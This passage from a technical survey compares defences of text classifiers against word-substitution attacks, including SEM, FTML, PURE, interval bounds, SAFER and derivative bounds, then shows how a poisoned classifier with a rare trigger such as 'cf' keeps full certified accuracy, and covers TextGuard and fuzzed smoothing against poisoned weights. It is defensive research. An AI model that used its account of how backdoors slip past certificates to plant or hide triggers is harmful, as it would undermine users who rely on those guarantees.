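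The effect of adversarial training on a backdoor seems to depend on how the method perturbs word vectors. A meaningless trigger such as "cf" has no synonyms, so in DNE and ASCC its hull is a single point. Its vector stays fixed while the surrounding words' vectors move, so on poisoned data these methods may strengthen the backdoor, as training on word swaps may. In ball training the vector of "cf" moves as well, which trains the classifier to give the target label for a whole neighbourhood of that vector. A2T replaces only words that have acceptable synonyms, so it would also leave "cf" in place. Other researchers have since planted backdoors in A2T-trained models, and some have moved the perturbations to deeper layers, a technique called latent adversarial training.

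## Experiments on changing the embeddings themselves

Dong and colleagues found that most of the protection from hull training came from the embedding layer. If so, a defender might change the word vectors directly and skip the search for damaging perturbations. The Synonym Encoding Method (SEM) and Fast Triplet Metric Learning (FTML) do this by making the classifier's representations of synonyms more alike. A third method, PURE, uses no list of synonyms and changes the vectors at the output end of the network.

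### Giving synonyms one code

SEM puts a lookup table in front of the classifier. The table replaces every word with one representative of its cluster of synonyms, and the classifier trains on the rewritten text in the ordinary way. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding*, build the table from the synonym-adjusted word vectors that TextFooler also uses:

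1. Sort the vocabulary by frequency, with the most common word first.
2. Take the next word that has no code and list its synonyms, meaning up to 10 nearest words within a Euclidean distance of 0.5.
3. If any of these synonyms already has a code, give the word the code of the nearest one. Otherwise the word becomes its own code.
4. Give the same code to every synonym on the list that still lacks one, and return to step 2.

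Suppose that "boring", "dull", "drab" and "grey" lie on a line in that order, which is also their order of frequency, and that each is 0.4 from the next. "Boring" is encoded as itself, and "dull" gets the same code. "Drab" is too far from "boring" to count as its synonym, but it gets the code through "dull", and "grey" gets it through "drab". All four words therefore reach the classifier as "boring", even though "grey" is 1.2 away from it.

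The result depends on the order. If "grey" were the second most common word, it would be its own code, and "drab" would share that code. Replacing "dull" with "drab" would then still change the classifier's input, even though the two words are only 0.4 apart.

If $E(x)$ is the rewritten text, any version $x'$ with $E(x')=E(x)$ gets the same label as $x$. A swap can therefore succeed only if the new word comes from a different cluster. Like A2T, SEM would leave a trigger such as "cf" in place.

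Wang and colleagues tested SEM on IMDB film reviews, AG's News and Yahoo! Answers, whose questions fall into ten topics. They ran three attacks on 200 texts for each model and dataset. The table gives percentages before and after SEM under the PWWS attack.

| Model | IMDB, clean | IMDB, attacked | AG's News, clean | AG's News, attacked | Yahoo, clean | Yahoo, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
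| Convolutional | 88.7 → 86.8 | 4.4 → 71.1 | 92.3 → 89.7 | 37.5 → 80.5 | 68.4 → 65.8 | 10.3 → 52.6 |
| LSTM | 87.3 → 86.8 | 2.2 → 77.3 | 92.6 → 90.9 | 30.0 → 86.5 | 71.6 → 69.0 | 21.1 → 54.9 |
| BERT | 92.3 → 89.5 | 40.7 → 89.3 | 94.6 → 94.1 | 68.0 → 88.5 | 77.7 → 76.2 | 34.3 → 66.8 |

For comparison, adding PWWS-altered texts equal to 10% of the training set raised the LSTM's accuracy under PWWS attack on IMDB only from 2.2% to 3.6%. SEM needs no such texts, and training with it takes about as long as usual.

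SEM was more robust to attack when it visited words in order of frequency. When Wang and colleagues shuffled the vocabulary, clean accuracy on IMDB hardly changed, but accuracy under attack fell well below that of ordinary SEM. Restoring the order of the 5,000 most common words recovered most of the loss for the convolutional network and the LSTM, and 400 words were enough for BERT.

The drawback is that the classifier can no longer tell the merged words apart. If "funny" and "laughable" shared a code, a compliment and an insult would look the same to it. To answer this objection, Wang and colleagues replaced 10% of the words in each AG's News test article with arbitrary words. An ordinary convolutional network lost only 2.4 points of accuracy.

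That is weak evidence, because many words in a news article usually indicate its topic, while the tone of a review can depend on a single word. The clean accuracies in the table are better evidence, and they fell by 0.5 to 2.8 points. An average loss of this size is tolerable for many uses, but it may occur mostly on texts where the label depends on a fine distinction.

### Pulling synonyms together with a triplet loss

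*Robust Textual Embedding against Word-level Adversarial Attacks* (Yang, Wang and He, 2022) presents FTML, which keeps a separate vector for every word but trains synonyms to have similar vectors. It uses metric learning, a way of training the distances between vectors that defenders have also applied to backdoors. FTML compares single words rather than whole texts because a text has far too many possible rewordings.

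For each word $w$ in a training text, the positives are its synonyms $S(w)$, up to eight nearest words within a distance of 0.5 in the adjusted vectors that SEM also uses. The negatives are a set $R$ of eight words drawn at random from the vocabulary. With $d$ for the Euclidean distance between two words' vectors in the classifier's own table, the loss is

$$L_{tr}(w)=\frac{1}{|S(w)|}\sum_{w'\in S(w)}d(w,w')-\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{\tilde w\in R}\min\big(d(w,\tilde w),\alpha\big)+\alpha.$$

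The first term pulls synonyms towards $w$. The second pushes the random words away until they are $\alpha$ away from $w$, after which they no longer affect the term. The training loss is the usual classification loss plus the average of $L_{tr}$ over the words of the text.

Take "dull" at $(0.4,\,0.2)$ with one synonym, "boring" at $(0.6,\,0.4)$, and one random word, "fun" at $(0.3,\,0.0)$. The distances are 0.28 and 0.22. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, the loss is

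$$0.28-\min(0.22,\,0.5)+0.5=0.56.$$

Suppose training brings "boring" to within 0.10 of "dull" and moves "fun" out to 0.45. The loss drops to $0.10-0.45+0.5=0.15$. Moving "fun" to 0.8 would lower it only to 0.10, because any distance above 0.5 counts as 0.5. The loss reaches zero only when "boring" and "dull" have identical vectors, so perfect training would merge synonyms much as SEM does.

Yang and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.7 times the average distance between words before training, or about 6.0 for GloVe vectors and 1.0 for BERT's. The push is necessary, as clean accuracy was lowest without it ($\alpha=0$), probably because words with several meanings drew unrelated groups of words together.

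The word "substantial" shows how FTML differs from SEM. It belongs to two groups of synonyms with related but different meanings, and SEM has to assign it to one of them. After FTML training, its average distance was 0.0004 from the first group, 3.85 from the second and 6.69 from a group of unrelated words. FTML therefore preserved some of the second meaning, but it practically merged "substantial" with the first group.

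Yang and colleagues attacked 1,000 texts from each dataset in four ways. This table gives clean accuracy on IMDB, accuracy under PWWS on IMDB, and the time for one pass through the training data.

| Training | Convolutional | LSTM | BERT | Minutes per pass, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.7 / 0.6 | 89.1 / 0.2 | 92.4 / 16.6 | 11 |
| SEM | 87.6 / 62.2 | 86.8 / 61.9 | 89.9 / 72.3 | 11 |
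| ASCC | 84.8 / 74.0 | 84.3 / 74.2 | 81.3 / 65.1 | 100 |
| FTML | 88.1 / 81.1 | 87.2 / 79.0 | 91.3 / 81.2 | 12 |

FTML was the most robust of the four on every model and reduced clean accuracy by 1.1 to 1.9 points. On Yahoo! Answers, it raised BERT's accuracy under PWWS from 20.7% to 70.0% and lowered clean accuracy from 77.0% to 74.8%. One pass took 384 minutes, compared with 371 for ordinary training and 2,523 for ASCC.

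SEM did much worse here than in its original evaluation, where BERT kept 89.3% on IMDB. Yang and colleagues attribute the gap to letting the attacker choose from eight neighbours of each word instead of four. FTML has not been tested against a similar change, because the attacks used the same eight neighbours it was trained on. BERT with FTML scored exactly 70.0% under all four attacks on Yahoo! Answers, as one would expect if swaps from that list barely alter the input, though swaps from another list might still alter it a great deal.

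Li, Xu and colleagues (2021) measured this effect on other defences in *Searching for an Effective Defender*, using BERT and AG News. When the defender no longer had the attacker's list, accuracy under TextFooler fell from 44.9% to 28.7% for DNE and from 39.0% to 28.2% for ASCC. They did not test SEM or FTML.

Newer work has not filled the gap. *S-GBT* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026), which trains classifiers to tighten provable bounds on the effect of a word swap, still includes a comparison with SEM but leaves out FTML. Its SEM figures match those from 2022 to the decimal, so they are probably copied.

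### Removing the dominant direction

PURE, short for "purified representation", works on the vectors that come out of a transformer's last layer. By then, each word piece's vector also reflects the words around it. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence*, stack these vectors into a matrix $X$ with one row per word piece. They then find the unit vector $v_1$ along which the rows are longest overall, the first principal component, and subtract each row's share of it:

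$$X\leftarrow X-(Xv_1)v_1^{\top}.$$

The vector $v_1$ comes from the singular value decomposition (SVD) of $X$, which writes $X$ as a sum of rank-one matrices $\sigma_i u_i v_i^{\top}$, ordered from largest to smallest. PURE removes the first of these matrices. It does this separately for each text, during both fine-tuning and inference.

Suppose the three words of "the film drags" have the vectors $(3,1,0)$, $(3,-1,1)$ and $(3,0,-1)$. The dominant direction is $(1,0,0)$, which accounts for 27 of the 31 units of squared length. Subtracting each vector's component in that direction leaves $(0,1,0)$, $(0,-1,1)$ and $(0,0,-1)$. The cosine similarity of "the" and "film" changes from 0.76 to −0.71 because the large component they shared had outweighed their differences.

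PURE then relates the words to one another using a form of self-attention without trainable weights, and averages the results into one vector for the text. To save time, Wang and colleagues approximate the SVD with random projections, so the output can vary slightly from run to run.

Wang and colleagues argue that isotropy, the even spread of vectors over all directions, makes models more robust. In ordinary BERT models, vectors crowd around a few directions, and common words such as "the" tend to align with the strongest one. Wang and colleagues hypothesize that attackers exploit these directions, and that a more even spread leaves fewer weak spots near the boundary between labels. The wider evidence on isotropy is mixed. Rudman and Eickhoff, whom they cite, found that making representations less isotropic improved performance on ordinary tasks.

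The evaluation covers eight datasets and uses the whole test set where one is public. The table shows BERT's accuracies before and after adding PURE, alongside the best result of any rival defence under TextFooler. The comparison includes nine rivals on the first six datasets, but only two on the commonsense question datasets SIQA and CSQA.

| Dataset | Clean | TextFooler | Best rival, TextFooler | PWWS |
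|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 92.1 → 90.9 | 6.3 → 30.4 | 18.1 | 13.8 → 36.0 |
| MR (film reviews) | 85.6 → 85.6 | 5.4 → 25.9 | 15.4 | 13.2 → 31.6 |
| CR (product reviews) | 92.3 → 88.8 | 4.0 → 37.2 | 15.2 | 10.6 → 33.5 |
| SUBJ (opinion or fact) | 97.4 → 96.8 | 25.3 → 67.9 | 50.3 | 42.0 → 73.8 |
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 84.4 → 82.2 | 2.3 → 17.2 | 22.0 | 4.4 → 18.6 |
| SICK (entailment) | 86.9 → 84.3 | 20.8 → 38.7 | 37.2 | 25.1 → 39.6 |
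| SIQA | 61.5 → 59.6 | 3.7 → 11.6 | 4.0 | not tested |
| CSQA | 57.2 → 56.0 | 3.3 → 7.6 | 4.8 | not tested |

These figures are worse than those for FTML, but the test was harder because TextFooler could choose from up to 50 neighbours and PURE had no list of synonyms to train on. PURE beat every rival on seven of the eight datasets. The exception was MRPC, where DNE did better under attack but had a clean accuracy of only 73.0%. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, PURE took 1.2 times as long to train and 1.1 times as long to classify text, while PGD took 3.3 times as long to train.

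It is less clear that removing the dominant direction deserves the credit. Wang and colleagues also tested the parts of PURE separately, with these accuracies under TextFooler:

| Version | SST-2 | MRPC |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 6.3 | 2.3 |
| Removal only | 10.3 | 7.8 |
| Self-attention only | 16.1 | 12.4 |
| Both, with exact SVD | 24.5 | 3.9 |
| Both, with random projections | 30.4 | 17.2 |

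Self-attention alone helped more than removal alone on both datasets. On MRPC, the full method lost nearly all its benefit when the SVD was exact, and clean accuracy fell to 75.8%. Wang and colleagues suggest that randomness makes attacks harder to construct.

That explanation is plausible, because TextFooler needs accurate confidence scores. Li and colleagues found that SAFER, which combines predictions for many random rewordings, kept 31.8% accuracy under TextFooler when it averaged the scores and 78.6% when it counted votes, which give the attacker much less information. A defence that works by hiding useful scores may fail against an attacker who queries the model repeatedly and averages the answers. Wang and colleagues did not test PURE against an adaptive attack, though they describe one that restricts its changes to directions PURE does not alter.

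### Fixed word vectors and transformers

SEM changes the text, so it works with any classifier. FTML fits convolutional networks and LSTMs most naturally, because they look up one fixed vector for each whole word.

A transformer uses context to change a word's representation at every layer, but this does not necessarily undo the merging. If two words have identical vectors at the first layer and occupy the same position, all later layers compute the same numbers for both. Vectors that are only close give less protection, since twelve layers can amplify a small difference.

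Word pieces cause a more practical problem. If BERT keeps one synonym whole and splits another into three pieces, the two have no single pair of vectors to bring together, and the swap also shifts the position of every later word. Yang and colleagues therefore added whole words to BERT's vocabulary until it covered the 50,000 most common words in the data. Each new word started with the average vector of its pieces. This expanded the vocabulary from 30,522 entries to 59,734. Accuracy under PWWS on IMDB was 81.2% with this vocabulary, compared with 64.7% when they covered only 30,000 words.

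SEM and FTML both identify synonyms without using context. This wastes one of a transformer's strengths, since a transformer can often use the surrounding words to determine which meaning of "substantial" applies. PURE, by contrast, acts after context has shaped the vectors, and Wang and colleagues tested it only on transformers.

The method's benefit varies widely between models. Accuracy under TextFooler on SST-2 rose from 9.9% to 37.8% for the large version of DeBERTa, but only from 10.4% to 16.8% for the large version of RoBERTa. For Qwen2.5, a generative model with half a billion parameters, it rose from 5.7% to 9.1%, and accuracy under PWWS did not change. Wang and colleagues think that generative models have several dominant directions. Removing three directions from Qwen2.5 raised accuracy under TextFooler to 13.2%, while removing five added little more and cut clean accuracy from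 93.5% to 87.6%. They tested no larger models, so the results are weak evidence of how well the method would work on current large language models.

### Are distant synonyms the cause?

Yang and colleagues attribute the vulnerability of text classifiers to similar inputs having dissimilar representations, an idea related to the one behind SEM. The best support comes from an experiment in which they froze trained FTML vectors and trained new networks on them in the ordinary way. On IMDB, a convolutional network built on these vectors kept 79.9% accuracy under PWWS, compared with 0.9% with frozen GloVe vectors. BERT kept 79.7%, compared with 22.0% with its original word vectors. Vectors trained in the convolutional network also protected an LSTM, which scored 80.2%. The protection therefore comes from the vectors and doesn't require training the later layers alongside them.

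Still, this shows only that nearby vectors are enough to stop substitution attacks. When two words have almost the same vector, swapping them can hardly affect the prediction, whatever made the original model vulnerable.

The distance a swap moves the vector is also a poor measure of the damage it does. In the earlier example, where the score for "negative" is $3v_1+4v_2$, replacing "dull" with "tedious" moves the vector by 0.57 and lowers the score by 0.4. Replacing "dull" with "fun" moves the vector by only 0.22 but lowers the score by 1.1. The effect of a swap depends on its direction and on how strongly later layers respond to that direction. None of the experiments on SEM, FTML or PURE tests the premise directly, which would mean checking whether, in an ordinary model, swaps between distant synonyms succeed more often than swaps between close ones.

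A rival explanation is that the altered texts contain rare wording. In *Less is More*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2023) examined successful rewordings from six attacks on three kinds of model. The altered text had a lower average word frequency in the training data than the original in 91% of cases, and a lower average word-pair frequency in 94%. One attack replaced "impressed" with "stunning" in "impressed by this tired retread". "Stunning" is the more common word, but "stunning by" never occurs in the training data.

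Any attack would show some of this tendency, since most words in a text are common and their neighbours are often rarer. But when Lu and colleagues swapped words at random, a convolutional network's confidence in the correct label was lower after swaps that reduced word frequency than after swaps that raised it.

They then trained classifiers on mixtures of synonyms, as DNE does, but moved each mixture towards rarer word pairs instead of towards higher loss. Averaged over three models and three attacks, accuracy under attack was 69.3% on IMDB, compared with 68.2% for the usual gradient search, and 85.5% on AG News, compared with 86.1%. Moving towards rarer pairs ignores the model's loss, but it produced training examples about as useful as those from the gradient search.

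Rarity could also account for part of SEM's success, because SEM replaces uncommon words with common ones and works best when it processes words in order of frequency. FTML may help rare words in a similar way, since each appearance of a common word also updates the vectors of its rarer synonyms. The two explanations are compatible, because a rare word gets little training, which could be why its vector ends up far from those of its synonyms.

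PURE adds little support for the premise about synonyms. It never compares them, and much of its gain comes from self-attention and randomness.

Words treated as similar are also often not synonyms in context. In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, Chiang and Lee (2022) classified 26,600 replacements that PWWS made in AG News articles. Only 20.2% were synonyms of the original word as used in its sentence, while 75.4% were synonyms of the word in another sense. For words that TextFooler replaced, they listed the 30 nearest neighbours in the adjusted vectors. On average, the list contained 0.22 synonyms in the right sense, 1.01 in a wrong sense, 1.55 other forms of the same word and 27.22 words that fit none of these categories.

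These counts are strict because only pairs listed in WordNet count as synonyms, and the shorter lists in SEM and FTML, which use a distance limit of 0.5, should be cleaner. Even so, many swaps that fool classifiers are between words that should have different vectors. In a review that says "I highly recommend it", an attack could replace "recommend" with "urge", which WordNet lists as a synonym in the sense of pushing for something. A classifier that treats the two words as identical will withstand that swap, but it will also miss the difference between them when it matters.

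## Mathematical guarantees and what they cover

A classifier would be provably robust to allowed swaps if every word shared one code with all its synonyms, because no swap could change its input. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* rejects this approach because synonyms form chains. Merging each word with its synonyms, their synonyms and so on would put 19,122 of the 50,000 vocabulary words into one class, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". SEM avoids this by using smaller clusters, but it doesn't guarantee robustness, because some allowed swaps replace a word with one from another cluster.

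The alternative is to keep the words distinct and prove that the differences between them are too small to change the label. Researchers have tried this using interval bounds, votes over randomly perturbed inputs, and bounds on derivatives.

### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) encloses the vectors of a word and its synonyms in a box, then computes how far each number in the network can move while the input stays inside the box. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* adapted the technique from image classifiers. In coordinate $j$, the box for the word $w$ runs from

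$$\ell_j=\min_{w'\in S(w)\cup\{w\}} v_{w',j}\qquad\text{to}\qquad u_j=\max_{w'\in S(w)\cup\{w\}} v_{w',j}.$$

In the earlier example, "dull" was at $(0.4,\,0.2)$, "boring" at $(0.6,\,0.4)$ and "tedious" at $(0.8,\,-0.2)$. Their box runs from 0.4 to 0.8 in the first coordinate and from −0.2 to 0.4 in the second.

A layer that computes $a\cdot v+b$ turns the box into the interval $[\mu-r,\;\mu+r]$, where

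$$\mu=a\cdot\frac{\ell+u}{2}+b,\qquad r=|a|\cdot\frac{u-\ell}{2}.$$

The example's score for "negative" was $s=3v_1+4v_2$. The centre of the box is $(0.6,\,0.1)$ and its half-widths are 0.2 and 0.3, so $\mu=2.2$ and $r=1.8$. The score therefore lies between 0.4 and 4.0. Any score above zero gives the label "negative", so this proves that all three words get that label. In a longer text, one such calculation covers every combination of synonyms.

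The interval is wider than necessary, since the three words score 2.0, 3.4 and 1.6. The value 0.4 comes from the corner $(0.4,\,-0.2)$, where there is no word. Further layers make the bounds looser. Suppose another unit computes $t=v_1-v_2$, which lies between 0.0 and 1.0, and the next layer outputs $s-t$. Interval arithmetic combines the lowest $s$ with the highest $t$, even though they occur at different corners of the box. This gives a lower bound of $0.4-1.0=-0.6$, so the proof fails. The three words give 1.8, 3.2 and 0.6, so none of them changes the label.

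In an ordinary network this slack usually makes the intervals useless, so the network has to learn to keep them narrow. Training minimises

$$(1-\kappa)\,L+\kappa\,\bar L,$$

where $\bar L$ is the largest loss that the intervals allow and $\kappa$ sets its weight. The boxes start as single points and grow to full size during training. Using full-size boxes from the start lowered certified accuracy by 5 points.

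The table shows results on 1,000 IMDB reviews, in per cent. "Random rewordings" means adding four randomly reworded copies of each training text.

| Model | Training | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under genetic attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | Ordinary | 0.1 | 7.9 |
| Convolutional | Random rewordings | 0.3 | 35.2 |
| Convolutional | IBP | 74.2 | 75.0 |
| LSTM | IBP | 63.0 | 64.7 |

The share of reviews on which a model withstands every allowed rewording lies between the two figures. For the convolutional network trained with IBP, they are less than a percentage point apart. With training on random rewordings, the share could be anywhere from 0.3% to 35.2%, so a failed proof is not evidence that an attack exists. Checking 1,000 reviews took 5 seconds, compared with over three hours for the genetic attack. However, IBP training lowered clean accuracy from 89% to 81%.

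### Training word vectors to shrink the boxes

Narrower boxes at the first layer mean narrower intervals everywhere else. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness-Aware Word Embedding Improves Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, train the word vectors for this purpose with the loss

$$L_{box}(w)=\sum_j\max_{w'\in S(w)}|v_{w,j}-v_{w',j}|-\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{\tilde w\in R}\min\big(d(w,\tilde w),\alpha\big)+\alpha.$$

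The terms with the random words $R$ are the same as in FTML, except that $d$ now adds up the differences in each coordinate. The new first term penalises the largest gap in each coordinate, because a single distant synonym is enough to stretch a box, whereas FTML reduces the average distance to the synonyms.

For "dull", the largest gaps are 0.4 and 0.4, which add up to 0.8. Suppose training halves both gaps by moving "boring" to $(0.5,\,0.3)$ and "tedious" to $(0.6,\,0.0)$. Then $s$ lies between 1.2 and 3.0 and $t$ between 0.1 and 0.6, so $s-t$ is at least 0.6. The proof that failed before now succeeds, with no change to the later layers.

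Combined with IBP training, the new vectors raised the certified accuracy of a convolutional network from 76.73% to 84.78% on IMDB, from 88.72% to 93.66% on Yelp reviews and from 69.15% to 76.95% on SST-2. The combination also did better than IBP alone when Wang and colleagues trained on part of each word's synonym list and certified against the full list.

The vectors alone are not enough for a proof, which also depends on how tightly one can bound the rest of the network. With one pass of ordinary training for the later layers, certified accuracy on IMDB was 72.37%. Further ordinary training lowered it, presumably because nothing stopped those layers from amplifying small differences. By contrast, freezing FTML's vectors was enough to stop most substitution attacks, but that is not a proof. Wang and colleagues could not extend their IBP training to BERT because its attention layers, which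 mix information between words, make the intervals too loose.

### Voting over random substitutions

*SAFER* treats the network as a black box. It replaces each word $w$ of the input with a random member of a perturbation set $P(w)$, which holds up to 100 related words. The classifier labels many of these random versions, and *SAFER* returns the most frequent label. Let $g(x,c)$ be the probability that a random version of $x$ receives the label $c$.

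Swapping "dull" for "tedious" changes the result only if it changes the random draws. If the two words' perturbation sets share 95 of their 100 members, one can pair up the draws so that they agree 95% of the time. Let $q_w$ be the smallest such overlap between $w$ and any of its synonyms. All the words then agree with a probability of at least the product of the overlaps, so for every allowed rewording $x'$,

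$$|g(x',c)-g(x,c)|\le q_x,\qquad q_x=1-\prod_{i=1}^{N}q_{w_i}.$$

In the worst case, the correct label's score falls by $q_x$ and the runner-up's rises by the same amount. An initial lead of more than $2q_x$ therefore guarantees that the correct label stays ahead.

If a review has two replaceable words with overlaps of 0.90 and 0.95, then $q_x=1-0.855=0.145$. A vote of 80% to 20% is enough, because the lead of 0.60 exceeds $2q_x=0.29$. With ten replaceable words, each with an overlap of 0.95, the lead would have to exceed 0.80. With fourteen, it would have to exceed 1, so even a unanimous vote would not be enough for a guarantee.

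IMDB reviews can be hundreds of words long, so the method works only if nearly all the overlaps are 1 or very close to it. *SAFER* achieves this by drawing $P(w)$ from the class of all words that chains of synonyms connect to $w$. If a class has at most 100 words, they all share the same perturbation set and have an overlap of exactly 1. This again merges synonyms, except that a random member represents each class. *SAFER* has to split only the very large classes, such as the one that might contain both "good" and "bad".

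The size limit is a compromise. With a convolutional network on IMDB, certified accuracy was 65.58% at a limit of 20 words, 81.16% at 100, and 65.13% at 1,000. At 1,000, the random versions had lost so much meaning that clean accuracy was only 67.54%.

*SAFER* uses only the classifier's output labels, so it also works with BERT, which reached a certified accuracy of 87.35% on IMDB. The proof is statistical because the vote comes from a sample, and a significance test keeps the risk of a false certificate to a chosen level, such as 1%. Certified accuracy also depends on the synonym table. When Wang and colleagues used the table from the IBP experiments in their comparison, SAFER with BERT certified only 69.20% of IMDB reviews.

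### Bounds on derivatives

A third approach limits how sharply the output can change with the input. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* introduces the growth bound matrix (GBM), whose entry $M_{ij}$ is an upper bound, over every possible input, on the absolute value of the derivative of output $i$ with respect to input coordinate $j$. If a word substitution moves the input by $\delta$, output $i$ changes by at most $\sum_j M_{ij}|\delta_j|$. Training adds the sum of all entries to the loss, which pushes the network towards smaller derivatives.

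This bound is easy to compute but doesn't account for the direction of each change. In the example, replacing "dull" with "tedious" moves both coordinates by 0.4, so the bound on the change in $s$ is $3\times0.4+4\times0.4=2.8$. This exceeds the starting score of 2.0, so the proof fails, although the real change is only 0.4 and IBP proved the label.

Bouri and colleagues add a bound on curvature, the smooth growth bound tensor (S-GBT). Its entry $T_{ijk}$ limits the second derivative of output $i$ with respect to coordinates $j$ and $k$. The combined inequality is

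$$|F_i(x+\delta)-F_i(x)|\le\sum_j M_{ij}|\delta_j|+\frac12\sum_{j,k}T_{ijk}|\delta_j||\delta_k|.$$

Let $F$ be the gap between the score of the correct label and that of its closest rival. Suppose that the gap is 1.0 and a swap moves one coordinate by 0.5. With a first-derivative bound of 1.2 and a second-derivative bound of 0.8, the gap changes by at most

$$1.2\times0.5+\tfrac12\times0.8\times0.5^2=0.6+0.1=0.7.$$

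It stays at 0.3 or more, which proves that the label is stable.

The curvature term does not help this proof. The bound of 1.2 already holds everywhere between the original and the altered input, so GBM alone limits the change in the gap to 0.6. Curvature would help if the first term contained the actual slope at $x$, as it does in an intermediate step of the derivation by Bouri and colleagues. If that slope were 0.4, the gap could change by at most $0.2+0.1=0.3$. Penalising curvature could still make training more effective, but experiments would have to test this.

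The inequality also covers only part of a classifier. For a convolutional network, $F$ is the convolutional layer with its pooling step. For an LSTM, $F$ is the step that processes a single word, and the training penalty uses only the last step in each reading direction. Guaranteeing the label of a whole text would require tracking the changes through all the earlier steps and the final layer.

Bouri and colleagues report a "certified robust accuracy" of 90.7% for S-GBT on Yahoo! Answers, 23.4 points above GBM. This figure is actually the accuracy under the PSO attack, measured only on texts the model had classified correctly before the attack. GBM's figures are identical to those in the earlier paper, which attacked random test texts, so the two methods' scores do not seem comparable. The last column of the table corrects for this by multiplying S-GBT's score by its clean accuracy. All figures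 in the table are percentages.

| Model and data | GBM, clean | GBM, under PSO | S-GBT, clean | S-GBT, under PSO as reported | S-GBT, share of all texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, IMDB | 90.2 | 84.3 | 79.4 | 92.3 | 73.3 |
| LSTM, IMDB | 89.6 | 84.3 | 88.4 | 92.4 | 81.7 |
| Convolutional, Yahoo | 72.8 | 67.3 | 63.3 | 90.7 | 57.4 |
| LSTM, Yahoo | 73.0 | 68.6 | 66.4 | 89.8 | 59.6 |

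By this measure, S-GBT does worse than GBM in every row, and also under the other two attacks, PWWS and the genetic algorithm. The evidence for the second-order method is therefore weak. GBM looks more useful, at least as a training method. Training an LSTM with GBM took 25 seconds per pass through IMDB, compared with nearly five minutes with IBP, and clean accuracy did not fall.

S-GBT covers only LSTMs and convolutional networks. GBM also covers S4, a sequence model whose basic step is linear and so has no curvature to penalise. Neither method bounds the attention layers of a transformer. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization* uses BERT only to supply vectors to an LSTM or convolutional network.

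### What a substitution certificate covers

All the complete proofs above cover only the rewordings in $S(x)$, not those of an attacker with a different list of synonyms. SAFER with BERT certified 87.35% of IMDB reviews against its own table, but in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization*'s tests it was only 9.5% accurate under TextFooler, which can choose words outside that table.

Triggers such as "cf" are further outside it still. Take any classifier $g$ with a certified accuracy of, say, 80%, and define a poisoned one by

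$$f(x)=\begin{cases}y_T & \text{if } x \text{ contains "cf"},\\ g(x) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If "cf" is not in any other word's synonym set, no allowed rewording of an ordinary review contains it. $f$ and $g$ give the same labels on all those rewordings, so $f$ is provably robust on the same reviews as $g$ and its certified accuracy is also 80%. Its ASR is still 100%, so certified accuracy on clean text does not limit how often such a trigger succeeds.

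The same mathematics can guarantee the wrong label for a triggered text and its synonym variants. Suppose a classifier adds up the scores of the words in a text, and a poisoned "cf" contributes −10. The review "dull" had a score between 0.4 and 4.0, so "dull cf" has one between −9.6 and −6.0. This proves that the classifier labels it "positive" whichever of the three synonyms the attacker uses. SAFER can give a similar result if "cf" has no synonyms. Its random substitutions leave "cf" in place, so the vote for "positive" can be unanimous, which is a larger lead than many clean reviews have.

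These cases do not count towards certified accuracy, but a user who doesn't know the correct label can see only that the prediction is very stable. The defence based on robustness-aware perturbations treats such stability as a warning sign.

A substitution certificate does limit one type of backdoor, in which the trigger is a choice of synonyms from the table. The triggered text $T(x)$ then belongs to $S(x)$, so a certificate for $x$ proves that the trigger fails on it. If 80% of the reviews from non-target classes have certificates for their correct labels, no trigger of this type can have an ASR above 20%. The certificates must be computed on the final trained model, which may be poisoned. The experiments above used clean training data, so they don't show how many reviews could be certified on a poisoned model.

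Derivative bounds cover slightly more than the substitutions in the synonym table, because they apply to any movement of the word vectors. In the example with a gap of 1.0 and a GBM bound of 1.2, a replacement word that differs from the original only in that coordinate must differ by more than 0.83 to change the label, even if it is a trigger. But an attacker who controls the embedding table can place the vector for "cf" as far away as necessary. Inserting a word also changes the length of the text, which neither GBM nor S-GBT accounts for.

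### Splitting the training data

A guarantee against backdoors has to allow for damage to the model as well as to the input. TextGuard (Pei et al., 2023) does this by keeping the trigger away from most of its classifiers. A fixed rule, called a hash function, assigns each word in the vocabulary to one of $m$ groups. TextGuard splits each training text into $m$ fragments, one per group, and trains a separate classifier on each group's fragments. It splits new texts the same way, and the $m$ classifiers vote.

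The word "cf" always goes to the same group, so only one classifier receives it in training or use. Suppose nine classifiers label a clean review "negative" by seven votes to two. Adding "cf" can change one vote, making it six to three. A trigger with words in two groups can make the vote five to four, and one with words in three groups could reverse the label. In general, a trigger that affects $k$ groups cannot change the label if the original lead is greater than $2k$.

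This argument holds even if the defender doesn't know which words form the trigger, and it applies to poisoned training data as well as to the input. However, it assumes that the trigger is short. The trigger sentence "I watched this 3D movie" can affect five groups, which is too many for nine classifiers even if their vote is unanimous. A biblical style or an unusual sentence structure may affect every group.

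The guarantee also covers only the stability of the vote, not its correctness. If an attacker has relabelled a negative review as "positive", all its fragments carry the false label, including those without the trigger. The proof shows that adding the trigger to a new text doesn't change the vote, but false labels may already have made the classifiers less accurate.

Splitting up the text itself reduces accuracy, because "not" and "good" may end up in different groups, so that no classifier receives both. *Certifying Language Model Robustness with Fuzzed Randomized Smoothing* (He, Yin and colleagues, 2025) reports tests in which TextGuard's clean accuracy on SST-2 ranged from 75.0% to 85.6%, depending on the attack.

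### Fuzzed randomised smoothing

He and colleagues consider a user who downloads poisoned pre-trained weights and fine-tunes them on clean data. The user never sees the poisoned data and cannot split it. Their method, fuzzed randomised smoothing (FRS), adds noise to both the weights and the text:

1. During fine-tuning, add random noise to the weights of the ten layers nearest the output. Afterwards, make 20 copies of the model with different noise.
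2. For each input, search for the part of the text where edits change the label probabilities most. This is the "fuzzing" in the name, after a way of finding software bugs by trying many altered inputs.
3. Make random edits to the text, with a higher probability $\omega_H$ inside the suspicious part than elsewhere. Edits can insert, delete, replace or transpose words.
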